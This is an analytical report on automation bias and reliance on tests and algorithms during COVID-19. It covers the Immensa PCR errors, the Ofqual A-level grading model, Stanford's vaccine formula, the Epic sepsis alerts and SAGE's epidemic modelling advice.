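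The investigators found no deliberate decision to ignore the concerns, and the staff were under great pressure. The incident team typically logged 8,000 issues a month, and the whole service was merging into a new body, the UK Health Security Agency. As in the cockpit experiments, busy people gave less attention to a system that had usually worked. Complacency explains why nobody watched the daily figures, but not how officials responded when they noticed that the two tests disagreed. They explained the disagreement without questioning the test they trusted, like the people in automation experiments who notice contradictory information and still follow the machine.

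### When was it reasonable to believe the PCR test?

An illustrative calculation shows how much depended on whether the laboratory was working. Suppose that 95 per cent of people with a positive lateral flow test are infected, and that a PCR test never gives a false positive. Then, of 2,000 people with positive lateral flow tests, 1,900 are infected and 100 are not. The table compares a laboratory that detects 95 per cent of infections with one that detects 20 per cent.

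| | Working laboratory | Faulty laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people with a negative PCR result | 95 | 1,520 |
| Uninfected people with a negative PCR result | 100 | 100 |
| Share of positive lateral flow tests contradicted by PCR | 10% | 81% |
| Chance that a person with conflicting results is infected | 49% | 94% |

If $s$ is the share of infections that the laboratory detects, the bottom row comes from

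$$P(\text{infected} \mid \text{lateral flow positive, PCR negative}) = \frac{0.95(1-s)}{0.95(1-s)+0.05}$$

The assumptions fit the national data reasonably well. Fetzer (2021), in *Measuring the Epidemiological Impact of a False Negative*, reports that before the error, PCR tests contradicted about 9 per cent of positive lateral flow tests, close to the 10 per cent in the table. The share then doubled to about 18 per cent. At the Bristol school it was 97 per cent, or 60 of 62 people. With a working laboratory, about 6 of the 62 would have had conflicting results.

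Even with a working laboratory, someone with a positive lateral flow test followed by a negative PCR test had about an even chance of being infected, so the negative result seems a poor reason to send them back to work. The rule made more sense when infections were rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of people are infected, and that lateral flow tests detect half of them and wrongly flag 1 per cent of everyone else. Out of 10,000 people, 50 infected people and 99 uninfected people would test positive. If all 99 uninfected people and two or three of the 50 infected people then had negative PCR results, someone with a negative PCR result would have only about a 2 per cent chance of being infected, and the PCR test would spare the 99 uninfected people from isolating.

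Before September 2021, trusting the PCR result was defensible, but only narrowly. The tests seldom disagreed, and when they did, either could be right. When disagreements doubled, people should have reconsidered their trust in the PCR result, because something had evidently gone wrong with one of the tests.

Officials could not tell from the doubling alone which test was at fault. If a bad batch of lateral flow tests had caused all of it, the chance that a person with conflicting results was infected would have fallen to about 24 per cent. If the person's sample had gone to the faulty laboratory, the chance was 94 per cent. Because these chances were so far apart, the officials had strong reason to send some samples to a second laboratory. In the meantime, they had little reason to tell everyone to act on the PCR result.

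Ordinary people could not see the national figures, but they could take another lateral flow test. If the chance of infection is 49 per cent after conflicting results, a second positive lateral flow test raises it to about 98 per cent. This uses the same accuracy figures as before and assumes that the two lateral flow tests err independently. They may not be fully independent, since something about a person's sample could produce a false positive twice. Symptoms would raise the chance further. In openDemocracy's *I raised an early alarm on PCR test scandal*, Beecher wrote that people in Stroud often had both symptoms and several positive lateral flow tests when they were told to go to school or work. These people had good reason to doubt the PCR result even if they had never heard of Immensa.

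### What people did with the wrong results

There is much less evidence about what individuals did than about what officials did. Independent SAGE (2021), a group of scientists who commented on the government's handling of the pandemic, said that many people with false negatives would have gone to school, to work and out into the community. That is a reasonable inference, but nobody followed up with them to check.

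The surviving accounts differ on whether people trusted their test results. Beecher described people who were worried by the instruction to go back to school or work, but did not say how many obeyed it. One parent told the testing service that she had kept her daughter at home despite a negative PCR result because the girl had two of the main symptoms. The BBC reported the case of Pam Bembenek, who died of COVID-19 in October 2021 after an outbreak in her Gloucestershire care home. Her granddaughter said a manager had told her that the virus came from a worker who had wrongly tested negative. If so, the worker may have had no reason to doubt the test, and the home may have relied on it when letting staff work.

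People in the South West seem to have kept most of their trust in testing. In customer feedback from September and October, 81 per cent of respondents there trusted the tests, compared with 87 per cent nationally. Lee and See would call this poor resolution, since trust barely fell when the quality of the results fell sharply. But most people who accept a false negative never learn that it was false, so most of those affected had no reason to trust the tests less.

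Anyone who went out because of a false negative relied too much on the test, but they were not necessarily careless. They were following official guidance, which still treated the PCR test as the deciding one while the agencies investigated it. An employer or a head teacher could also cite that guidance when asking them to come back. Blaming the people who trusted a false negative for automation bias would overlook the role of those who decided that the PCR result should be final.

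### How many more people caught the virus

The most persuasive evidence that some people changed their behaviour is that infections rose in the places where the laboratory's errors were concentrated. The economist Fetzer estimated the increase using synthetic control. He compared 13 districts in the South West that community reports had identified as badly affected with a mix of districts outside the region. The mix was weighted to match the 13 on earlier cases, testing, vaccination and other measures, so any gap in infections that opened after 2 September was probably due to the laboratory.

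While the laboratory was operating, the 13 districts reported 12,971 fewer cases than the comparison. After it stopped, they reported 20,853 more, or 1.6 extra cases for every missing one. But some of the later cases were people who had received a false negative and then tested again. If all the missing cases reappeared this way, the ratio falls to 0.6. Fetzer therefore estimates 0.6 to 1.6 further infections per false negative, or 25,800 to 68,800 in total if the effect was the same for all 43,000.

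The estimate could be too low, because some of the comparison districts probably received false negatives too. It could also be too high if people took more tests after the announcement, but Fetzer found that testing rose too little to account for the surge. He also found that people in the 13 districts took about 109,000 fewer tests than expected while the laboratory was operating. He suggests this was because fewer people learned that a contact had the virus.

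The UK Health Security Agency later made its own estimate from lateral flow results, which the laboratory's error had distorted less. It estimated that reported cases rose by about 24,000 in the nine worst-affected areas, with a range of roughly 6,000 to 34,000. With unreported infections included, the estimate was about 55,000, or just over two for each wrong result. That is higher than Fetzer's range mainly because he counted only reported cases. Counting only those, the agency's figure is about one per wrong result, in the middle of his range. Its central estimates for those areas also included about 680 extra hospital admissions and just over 20 extra deaths, but the ranges for both included zero.

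These estimates measure the effect of the whole failure, not just of misplaced trust. A false negative could lead a person to go back to work, their family to take no precautions, or contact tracers not to follow up the case. Even if the person ignored the PCR result and stayed at home, nobody would have warned their contacts.

### How people read a negative lateral flow test

The Immensa results were false negatives from a test that officials had called the gold standard. Lateral flow tests gave false negatives much more often and could miss up to half of infected people without symptoms. Before the Immensa failure, researchers had asked whether the public understood this.

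In *Reducing false reassurance following negative results from asymptomatic coronavirus (Covid-19) testing*, Batteux, Bonfield and colleagues (2022) asked 1,200 British adults in March 2021 to imagine that they had tested negative on a lateral flow test. The researchers randomly varied the wording of the result. Participants then chose one of four statements, and the correct one was "I am most likely not infectious with coronavirus".

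| Message | Chose the correct statement |
|---|---|
| The result is negative | 54% |
| Adds that the person was probably not infectious at the time (the wording then in use) | 71% |
| Also adds that there is still a chance they may be infectious | 89% |
| Also adds a diagram showing the remaining risk | 91% |

Adding one sentence therefore removed most of the misunderstanding, and the diagram added little. According to the NIHR (2024), which funds health research in England, the experiment led NHS Test and Trace to change the message it sent to people with negative lateral flow results.

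The misunderstanding may have mattered less than the percentages suggest. For their diagram, Batteux and colleagues assumed that 1 per cent of people were infected and that the test caught half of them. On those figures, only about 1 in 200 people with a negative result would be infected, so the wrong answer, "I am not infectious", would still be true of the other 199. The belief is more dangerous in someone with a known exposure. If their chance of infection was 30 per cent before the test, it would still be about 18 per cent after a negative result.

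The messages did not affect what people said they would do either. Half of the participants also saw a reminder to keep following the rules, which made no difference to their intention to wash their hands, avoid meeting others and so on. The average intention score was already 6.4 out of 7. England was in lockdown at the time, so a negative test did not allow anyone to do anything new, and people can easily claim good intentions about an imaginary test. The experiment shows that people can misread a negative result, but not that they then take more risks.

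Other work suggests that many people were sceptical of negative results. In *The social media response to twice-weekly mass asymptomatic testing in England*, users pointed out that a negative result applied only to the moment of the test, and some worried that it would make other people relax. *Perception of COVID-19 Testing in the Entire Population*, a survey of participants in a mass testing programme, found that most people realised their result might be wrong, and that doubts grew between the first test and the last.

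Labels can also falsely reassure people. *‘Immunity Passports’ for SARS-CoV-2* describes an experiment on antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection. When the label contained the word "immunity", 19 per cent of participants took the result to mean they faced no future risk, compared with 10 per cent when it contained "antibody".

### The NHS COVID-19 app

The NHS launched its contact tracing app in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. It used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, and if a user reported a positive test, it could send people who had been close by an alert telling them to isolate. *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (Dowthwaite, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,001 people in the UK in December 2020.

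People had downloaded the app more than 21 million times, equivalent to 56 per cent of smartphone owners aged 16 and over. In the survey, 51 per cent of those who had heard of the app had it on their phones, 8 per cent had deleted it, and 27 per cent did not intend to install it. But only 71 per cent of users kept contact tracing on all the time, while 20 per cent had it on sometimes and 2 per cent never had it on.

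The app had told 66 of the people surveyed to isolate, and 45 per cent of them said they had fully complied. Among users it had not alerted, 71 per cent said they would fully comply if told to isolate. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because, with only 66 people in the alerted group, the true rate of full compliance could easily be from 33 to 57 per cent. Those who received alerts may also have had jobs or households that made isolation harder than it would have been for the other users.

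Full compliance is a demanding standard, too. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant following the instruction entirely, people who had received an alert rated their compliance at 4.1 on average. The others predicted 4.6 for themselves. Many of those who did not comply fully may have stayed at home except to buy food, which would still have prevented most of their contacts.

In July 2021, as infections rose and the government lifted restrictions, the app sent hundreds of thousands of alerts a week. Newspapers called it the "pingdemic" and reported that users were deleting the app or switching off its contact tracing. The December survey came too early to measure this, but it shows that a minority of people were already deleting the app or switching off contact tracing months before the surge. Some might reasonably have switched it off to avoid false alarms, such as a receptionist who sits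 behind a protective screen all day.

The app still seems to have been useful. Dowthwaite and colleagues cite an evaluation which estimated that the app sent alerts to 1.7 million people and reduced cases in the second wave by about a quarter. It also found that only 28 per cent of people were actively using the app. Contact tracing can work without everyone taking part, because each person who isolates at the right time can prevent a chain of infections. But wider use would presumably have prevented more infections, so under-reliance on the app was harmful.

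### Why people might accept one result and evade another

A negative test let people do what they already wanted to do, while an alert from the app meant they were asked to stay at home for ten days or more. One explanation for people's different responses is that they accept advice more readily when it frees them than when it restricts them. *Sense and sensitivity* argues that negative results are most likely to increase the spread of the virus when they exempt people from restrictions that apply to everyone else. This may be why the wording of the result made no difference to people's intentions in the lockdown experiment, when a negative result did not exempt anyone from restrictions.

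Whether people follow automated advice depends on who bears the burden of following it, as well as how large that burden is. Suppose that 1 in 15 people who receive an alert is infected. If all 15 isolate, 14 do so for no benefit, and even the infected person mainly protects others. A user who ignores the alert may understand the app and have decided not to isolate for other people's safety. It would be wrong to call that decision algorithm aversion. The radiologists who ordered unneeded scans on the advice of a sham AI were in a different position, because the burden of following the advice fell on their patients.

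The law may also help explain the gap, though this would be part of the cost explanation, since the threat of a fine makes disobedience expensive. In England, people had a legal duty to isolate if they tested positive or a contact tracer told them to, but an alert from the app was only advice. If this was the main reason for the gap, people should have obeyed contact tracers more than the app. The survey cannot show whether they did. It found that 74 per cent of people without the app would follow a caller's instruction "very much" or "entirely", but these were intentions, reported by people who had chosen not to use the app.

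Lost pay may also explain why some people did not isolate. A warehouse worker without sick pay loses far more by isolating than an accountant who can work from home. If pay was the main reason, most people who failed to isolate should have been those who stood to lose wages. Dowthwaite and colleagues did not compare compliance by income or sick pay, so their survey cannot show whether this was the case.

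Distrust explains the decision not to install the app better than the burden of having to isolate does. Among survey respondents who did not intend to install it, 40 per cent said they did not want to be tracked, 30 per cent thought it would not work and 27 per cent did not trust the people who built it. Only 6 per cent said they did not want to be told to isolate. Among people who had deleted the app, 11 per cent gave that reason, and the most common reason was that they thought the app was ineffective. People may be reluctant to give a selfish reason, but non-users also trusted the government and the NHS less than users did.

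It explains less well why users failed to isolate. They generally considered the app reliable and trustworthy, and most said they would obey it completely if they received an alert. Those who had received one reported doing less. The most likely reason is that they then faced the real difficulties of isolating, though some people may have overstated their intentions.

Few people seem to have been reacting against automation itself. Among those who had the app, had deleted it or planned to install it, only 19 per cent knew that it decided by itself whom to alert, and most thought humans were involved.

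The evidence is weaker for the other half of the explanation, that people readily accept results that free them. Officials advised people to act on the PCR results that turned out to be wrong, so someone who returned to work may have been glad of the permission or may have been following instructions. Obedience cannot explain everything, since the government also backed the app's alerts and many users did not fully follow them. To separate the two motives, researchers would need to know what people did when their tests disagreed and nobody told them which to believe.

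## How did institutions use algorithms during the pandemic?

In August 2020, a statistical model lowered about 39 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers in England had proposed. The exam regulator had known about one of the model's worst faults since May but withdrew the grades only after a public outcry. In April 2020, a hospital in Michigan took only a few weeks to disable a medical alert that was going off too often, because nurses complained and a committee had the power to act.

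An institution can go wrong when its managers decide to accept a formula's output without having anyone judge individual results. This is closer to what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse than to automation bias, which can only affect someone who sees a machine's advice. Warning staff about automation bias does not help if none of them sees a result before it goes out.

### How the exam model worked

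Students in England take A levels at about 18, and universities offer them places on condition that they get particular grades. The government cancelled the exams in March 2020. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told England's exam regulator, Ofqual, to find another way to award grades and to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years.

Teachers gave each student the grade they thought the student would most likely have achieved, and also ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* describes how the model then worked for most classes:

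1. It took the grades that the school's previous students had received in the subject.
2. It adjusted that distribution if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
3. It handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose a school has 20 history students, and that in past years 10 per cent of its history students got an A, 30 per cent a B, 40 per cent a C and 20 per cent a D. If this year's group did about as well in earlier exams as past groups, the model awards 2 As, 6 Bs, 8 Cs and 4 Ds. The student ranked third gets a B and the student ranked first gets an A, whatever grades their teachers proposed. The student ranked first can't get an A*, the top grade, even if she is the best history student the school has ever had and would have earned one.

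Small classes were an exception, because past results are a poor guide to how a handful of students will do. Ofqual measured class size using both current and past entries. Classes of up to 5 kept their teachers' grades, classes of more than 15 got the model's, and those in between got a blend. Teachers tended to grade generously, so students in small classes did better. Latin classes were small at 72 per cent of the schools and colleges that entered students, and the share of Latin students with an A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction. In psychology, where only 8 per cent had small classes, the difference was 0.5 points.

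Ofqual had considered offsetting this generosity by marking larger classes more severely, but rejected the idea as unfair to the students in them. Independent schools gained from the exception because they had more small classes, and critics attacked this advantage first when the results came out.

### Were the teachers' grades better?

Of 718,276 A-level grades, the model left 58.7 per cent as the teachers had proposed, raised about 2 per cent and lowered the rest. Most of the lowered grades fell by one step, but 3.5 per cent of all grades, or about 25,000, fell by two or more.

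A lowered grade was not necessarily a wrong one. Ofqual's figures show how far the teachers' proposals departed from the previous year's results:

| Share of A-level grades | 2019 results | Teachers' proposals, 2020 | Model's results, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| A or above | 25.2% | 37.7% | 27.6% |
| B or above | 51.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |

It is very unlikely that students improved so much in a year that 50% more of them deserved an A or better. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day, although they knew that some students have a bad day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so accepting every grade that teachers proposed would have penalised students whose teachers had been strict.

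Ofqual tested the model on data from 2019. In 51 of 55 subjects, it predicted more than 90 per cent of students' grades to within one grade, which Ofqual considered broadly comparable to the consistency of exam marking. Accuracy to within one grade is reasonable for national statistics but weak for individuals, since a student who needs a B and gets a C can lose a university place. The test left out schools with fewer than 10 entries in a subject.

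The model may therefore have been more accurate than the teachers on average, while being clearly wrong about some students. Someone using it as a decision aid could have kept most of its results and overridden the ones that made no sense. *Exam Results 2020*, an internal Cabinet Office note (MacNamara, 2020), reports that one exam board suggested the model had produced bizarre combinations, such as a D in maths and an A in further maths for the same student. A teacher would have questioned those grades at once, but teachers did not see the results in time.

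### Why the grades went out anyway

Ofqual could have stopped the model and knew about its faults. In May 2020, it responded to criticism that the model would penalise improving schools and high-performing students in low-performing schools. It concluded that it could not correct these problems without creating unfairness elsewhere.

Jon Coles, a former senior official who ran a large group of schools, wrote to the Department for Education in June to object that the model used teachers' rankings but mostly not their grades, and he met Williamson on 15 July. Williamson then told Ofqual he was worried about how many grades the model would lower, but Ofqual said it could not make the model more flexible, and the discussion turned to appeals. Coles told the UK's COVID-19 inquiry in 2025 that Williamson had conceded Coles might be right but said it was too late to do anything. According to Tes,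 a magazine for teachers, Williamson told the inquiry that he did not recall saying this, and that there had been too much "groupthink" about using a standardised system.

On 31 July, Tim Oates of Cambridge Assessment, which runs one of the exam boards, wrote to the department about the high performers. His team had identified between 400 and 4,000 students whom the model would disadvantage, depending on the version used, and he suggested giving universities their names so that admissions staff could treat them more sensitively. The department passed this on to Ofqual, and the decision was again to rely on appeals. Exam boards could probably have had people review even 4,000 cases in the two weeks before results day.

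Appeals were a poor substitute for such a review. Williamson had originally asked for a process that checked whether the right data had gone into the calculation and whether the exam board had applied the method correctly. An excellent student at a weak school might have had no grounds for appeal, because the data were right and the method had worked as designed. Officials spent the last weeks trying to widen the grounds. Two days after results came out, Ofqual published guidance on using mock exam grades in appeals and withdrew it within hours, according to Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests*.

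The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that regulators in all four UK countries had mostly checked their models' results in aggregate, with little human review of individual grades before results day. The Office considered the complaints about individual students' grades predictable. It also found limited agreement among professional statisticians about the methods. The regulators had little time, but they had not shown the methods to a wide enough range of experts.

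Automation bias explains only part of this, because Ofqual knew about the high performers and judged that any remedy would be worse. Ministers had also decided that preventing grade inflation came first. MacNamara notes that nobody seriously tested that aim at the start, although the government was being much more generous elsewhere, such as in its scheme to pay the wages of people who could not work.

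The department deferred more, but mainly to people. In its statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), it said it "took reassurance" from the panel of experts overseeing Ofqual's work. MacNamara found that officials had questioned Ofqual about high performers and equality but had not tested the technical side of the model, and that it was unclear whether they understood it. Ofqual shared the full details late, possibly to protect its independence. The officials who later trusted the Immensa laboratory's PCR results were also following specialist advice about a system they could not easily check.

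Scotland abandoned its own standardised grades on 11 August, two days before England's results came out, but England still went ahead with its standardised grades. Ofqual backed down on 17 August, after several days of public anger and not because of any new discovery about the model. According to Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021*, exam boards then awarded the teachers' grades unless the model's grade was higher.

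When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, Williamson promised to trust teachers "rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that public bodies would now avoid useful models for fear of a similar reaction. That would be algorithm aversion if the models they rejected were better than the human judgement they used instead. Nobody can tell whether the algorithm's 2020 grades were more accurate than the teachers' grades, because the students never sat the exams.

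### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine, a hospital and medical school in California, used a formula to rank its staff for its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Only seven doses were for residents, the junior doctors who do much of the work on the wards. According to RTInsights' *Stanford’s Vaccine Mishap Blamed on Complex Algorithm*, Stanford had 1,300 residents, and some doses went to administrators and to doctors who were seeing patients remotely.

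STAT News' *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (2020) describes the formula as rules-based, meaning that people chose the factors instead of having software learn them from data, so it was not AI in the usual sense. Residents ranked low because they were young and had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation, according to a chief resident's email reported in Talking Points Memo's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*.

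For example, suppose a formula gives one point for each decade of age and up to five points for the risk of infection where a person works. A 62-year-old administrator in a low-risk office scores 6 for age and 1 for location, a total of 7. A 29-year-old resident who moves between COVID-19 wards scores 2 for age, and if the formula treats her blank location as zero, that is her total. A location score of 5 would have tied her with the administrator, and a sensible weight on patient contact would have put her well ahead.

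This fault was much easier to find than the faults in the exam model, because anyone could have counted the residents on the list and seen, without statistical training, that seven was too few. A resident told The Stanford Daily (*Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*) that the hospital had left residents, programme directors and department chairs out of the decision. These were the people most likely to notice that colleagues on the wards were missing from the list.

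A manager who noticed the seven residents but approved the list because the formula seemed careful would have shown automation bias, while one who never counted them would have shown complacency or assumed that checking was someone else's job. Other hospitals used a simpler method. The University of California's hospital in San Francisco asked a group of staff to study the guidelines and put employees with the most patient contact first, including janitors, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*.

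Stanford's doctors protested on 18 December. The chief medical officer apologised for "several unintended missteps", and the hospital dropped the formula and gave residents more doses. Residents could get the error corrected quickly because they knew they had been left out, worked in the same building as the people responsible, and could still receive the vaccine when more doses arrived.

### The lost case records

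Some errors have no obvious victim who would report them. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, Public Health England, the agency that handled the country's case data, failed to pass 15,841 COVID-19 cases to contact tracers on time. *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, by Fetzer and Graeber, puts this at around 15 to 20 per cent of all cases in that period. An Excel spreadsheet can hold only a limited number of rows, and the records that didn't fit were cut off. Officials discovered the problem on 3 October.

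The failure was an omission error, and a simple count of the records going into and coming out of the file would have exposed it. People who should have had a warning call could not report the fault because they did not know anyone was supposed to call them.

Researchers could treat the mistake as a natural experiment on contact tracing, because some areas lost a larger share of their cases than others for reasons that had little to do with the epidemic. Fetzer, whose estimates for the Immensa failure relied on a similar comparison between places, did this with Thomas Graeber of Harvard Business School in *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021). They found large effects, and in a summary of the paper Graeber said these implied that contact tracing might matter even more than they had previously thought. If so, the loss of the records would have caused many infections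 that timely calls could have prevented.

However, the rapid review *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* rates the evidence on contact tracing as inconclusive. Twelve of its 13 studies are modelling exercises, which generally favour contact tracing. The review rates the other, a natural experiment on a failure of the tracing system, as high in quality but "not suggestive" of a benefit. The lost records delayed warnings to a great many people, but estimates of the resulting harm are less certain.

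### When people switched the system off

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works best when it starts early. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that calculates patients' risk of sepsis from their records and alerts staff when it is high. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses said there were too many.

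*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later applied to. Before the pandemic, a fever in a hospital patient was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis. Fever became a much weaker sign when the wards filled with people who had fevers from COVID-19. An earlier example is Google Flu Trends, an influenza-tracking product that failed to capture the swine flu epidemic.

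One of the letter's authors chaired the committee that switched off the model, so the letter is partly the committee's own account of its decision. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the number of alerts had really gone up. At hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, they compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

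| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of alerts rose by 43 per cent even though the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. The alert rate rose from 9 to 21 per cent partly because the hospitals cancelled routine operations, which removed healthier patients who rarely set off alerts. If those patients had set off none, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have produced a rate of about 14 per cent, so the rest of the increase must have come from additional alerts.

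Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, so some of the additional alerts may have been correct because the remaining patients were sicker. The hospital could justify a pause without knowing this, because even accurate alerts take up nurses' time and the usual response to them was designed for bacterial sepsis, not COVID-19. Pausing the alerts also carried little risk. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a University of Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, in which a sepsis algorithm missed two-thirds of cases and rarely found any that staff had not already flagged.

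Without a pause, each nurse would have had to decide how many alerts to ignore. Some would have kept responding to every alert, while others would have stopped checking them. By pausing the alerts, the committee made one decision for everyone, which it could reverse later.

The nurses had an advantage over exam officials because they repeatedly saw both the alert and the patient. They also had somewhere to report problems. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals make such reporting easy for clinicians and tell them what happened as a result. Coles and Oates also reported a problem before it caused harm, but the department they told did not control the model, and the regulator they told had already decided not to change it. The hospital could return to relying on its staff's judgement within a day, whereas Ofqual had no exam results to use instead.

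YouTube also relied more on software during the pandemic to remove videos that human reviewers would otherwise have assessed, and later returned some of this work to people. Someone whose harmless video is removed can appeal, but a viewer who sees a harmful video the software missed may never report it. A company that judges its software by successful appeals will therefore learn more about wrongful removals than about harmful videos it has left up.

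### AI for diagnosing and treating COVID-19

Researchers also built many new models to diagnose COVID-19 or predict which patients would become seriously ill. Wynants and colleagues reviewed prediction models, Roberts and colleagues reviewed models that read medical images, and both groups found the models unfit for clinical use. A bad published model can directly harm patients only if a hospital adopts it and its staff act on it.

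Before anyone had shown that AI worked for COVID-19, some hospitals were using it to predict which patients would deteriorate. Finlayson and colleagues cite an April 2020 STAT report on this practice, and Wong and colleagues cite an evaluation of one such tool, a "deterioration index" that was already widely used. Hospital managers took a risk by using an untested model in an emergency, but doctors over-relied on it only if they followed its wrong predictions. The number of hospitals that installed a model therefore does not show how often doctors over-relied on one.

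In one trial, AI clearly helped with a narrower task. Doctors treating COVID-19 often want to know what percentage of a patient's lungs the disease has affected, and radiologists estimate this from a CT scan. Bercean, Birhala and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT*, found that radiologists tend to overestimate it. They suggest that people compare lengths and do not adjust enough for area or volume. If one circle's diameter is 80 per cent of another's, its area is only 64 per cent as large, and for spheres the volume is only 51 per cent as large.

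Forty radiologists first viewed artificial images with the diseased area already marked, so they only had to estimate its share of the lung. They were fairly accurate on images designed to be easy, but overestimated by about 10 percentage points more on images designed to mislead the eye. More experienced radiologists made smaller errors but still overestimated. In the reports of 109 real patients, the average overestimate was about 16 percentage points.

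The trial took place at a Romanian hospital in early 2022. A computer randomly assigned each scan to be read with or without the AI's estimate and coloured markings of the affected areas. Two other radiologists had marked the scans in detail to provide the correct answer. Radiologists overestimated lung involvement by an average of 9.5 percentage points on the 38 scans read without AI and 1.0 point on the 38 read with it. Patients in neighbouring categories of severity differ by about 15 to 25 points on average, so an error of nearly 10 could affect how doctors classify a patient.

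The trial was small, and some of the researchers were affiliated with Rayscape, the company that makes the software. Individual readings may have been less accurate than the average overestimate of 1.0 point suggests, because estimates that are too high and too low cancel out. The trial also did not follow patients to see whether better estimates led to better treatment. But it randomly assigned the AI's help and measured the estimates in radiologists' actual reports, so it is better evidence of a benefit than a comparison between hospitals that chose to buy the software and hospitals that did not.

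The radiologists may have copied the AI's number in some cases, but the researchers deliberately did not track how they used it. Copying would have worked well because the AI's typical error was only about 4 points. These radiologists improved by moving towards the estimates of a real system that was usually close, whereas Bernstein's went wrong by agreeing with a sham system that gave false results. The trial does not show whether the radiologists in it would have noticed a badly wrong estimate.

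## How far did governments and the public defer to models and guidance?

British ministers often said in 2020 that they were "following the science". They sometimes followed scientific advice, sometimes rejected it, and at least once did not ask for it. Most people complied with the first lockdown, but fewer than half of those with symptoms said they had isolated fully. Some organisations kept disinfecting surfaces long after scientists had concluded that the virus rarely spread that way.

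### What an epidemic model supplies

An epidemic model calculates how an infection would spread if certain assumptions held, such as how often people meet and how easily they infect each other. Small changes in the assumptions can change the answer a great deal, because infections multiply. If there are $I_0$ infections today and the number doubles every $d$ days, the number after $t$ days is

$$I(t) = I_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

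Starting from 1,000 infections, a doubling time of 5 days gives about 48,500 infections after 28 days, while a doubling time of 3.5 days gives 256,000. A minister who is told the doubling time is 5 days when it is really 3.5 will think he has 28 days to prepare for 48,500 infections, when he has about 20.

Modellers produce forecasts, which are estimates of what will happen, such as the number of cases next week, and scenarios, which are estimates of what would happen under stated conditions. In March 2020, Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London calculated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if neither the government nor individuals did anything to reduce contact. Nobody expected that condition to hold, so the much lower death toll does not show that the calculation was wrong.

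Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, found that ministers failed to grasp the difference between forecasts and scenarios (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). In autumn 2020, the UK government publicly used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown. Politicians and newspapers then treated these scenarios as predictions and attacked the modellers when events turned out differently.

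The models also typically treated people's behaviour as constant unless a policy changed it, a limitation that ministers needed to know about. Ferguson told the inquiry that few models predict other changes in behaviour, because scientists don't understand them well enough to quantify them. If frightened people stay at home without an order, such a model will overestimate how bad the epidemic would be if the government did nothing.

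### How the advice reached ministers

Teams from several universities compared their models in a modelling group called SPI-M-O, which reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022 and gave ministers a single agreed view in its minutes. Its two chairs also briefed the prime minister in person. They were Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer.

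One of SPI-M-O's chairs estimated that reaching agreement delayed advice by two days at most. In return, ministers got a view that several teams had checked, but minority opinions did not appear in the minutes. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, told the inquiry that presenting only one view gave ministers too few options. England's deputy chief medical officer, Jonathan Van-Tam, replied in effect that a prime minister faced with several opinions would ask which expert to believe and end up acting on one person's view.

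Hallett mostly sided with Van-Tam, but said future minutes should state how confident the group is and why it is uncertain, which SAGE had done only occasionally. A minister who can't tell firm advice from tentative advice has little basis for deciding when to question it. Andrew Morris, who chaired Scotland's advisory group, said governments often prefer a single best prediction.

Ministers also struggled with the material. Vallance wrote in his diary that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, was "bamboozled" in May 2020 and unable to grasp doubling times in July. Helen MacNamara, the senior official who reviewed the exam results, said many ministers were not confident they could understand technical material. Ministers rarely questioned any scientists directly other than Whitty, Vallance and their counterparts in the other UK nations. Hallett found no evidence that politicians in Northern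 Ireland had asked to see the papers behind the advice.

### The delay in March 2020

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarised the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late". According to the inquiry, the lockdown of 23 March should have started a week earlier, which would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. Earlier and lighter restrictions might have made a lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

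For most of that time, ministers were not ignoring advice to lock down. Pagel's *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic* points out that SAGE recommended a lockdown only a few days, or at most a week, before it began. One reason was that the scientists were guessing what ministers would accept. John Edmunds, a modeller, told the inquiry that his group was slow to model lockdowns in detail because it was not clear that such radical measures were politically acceptable.

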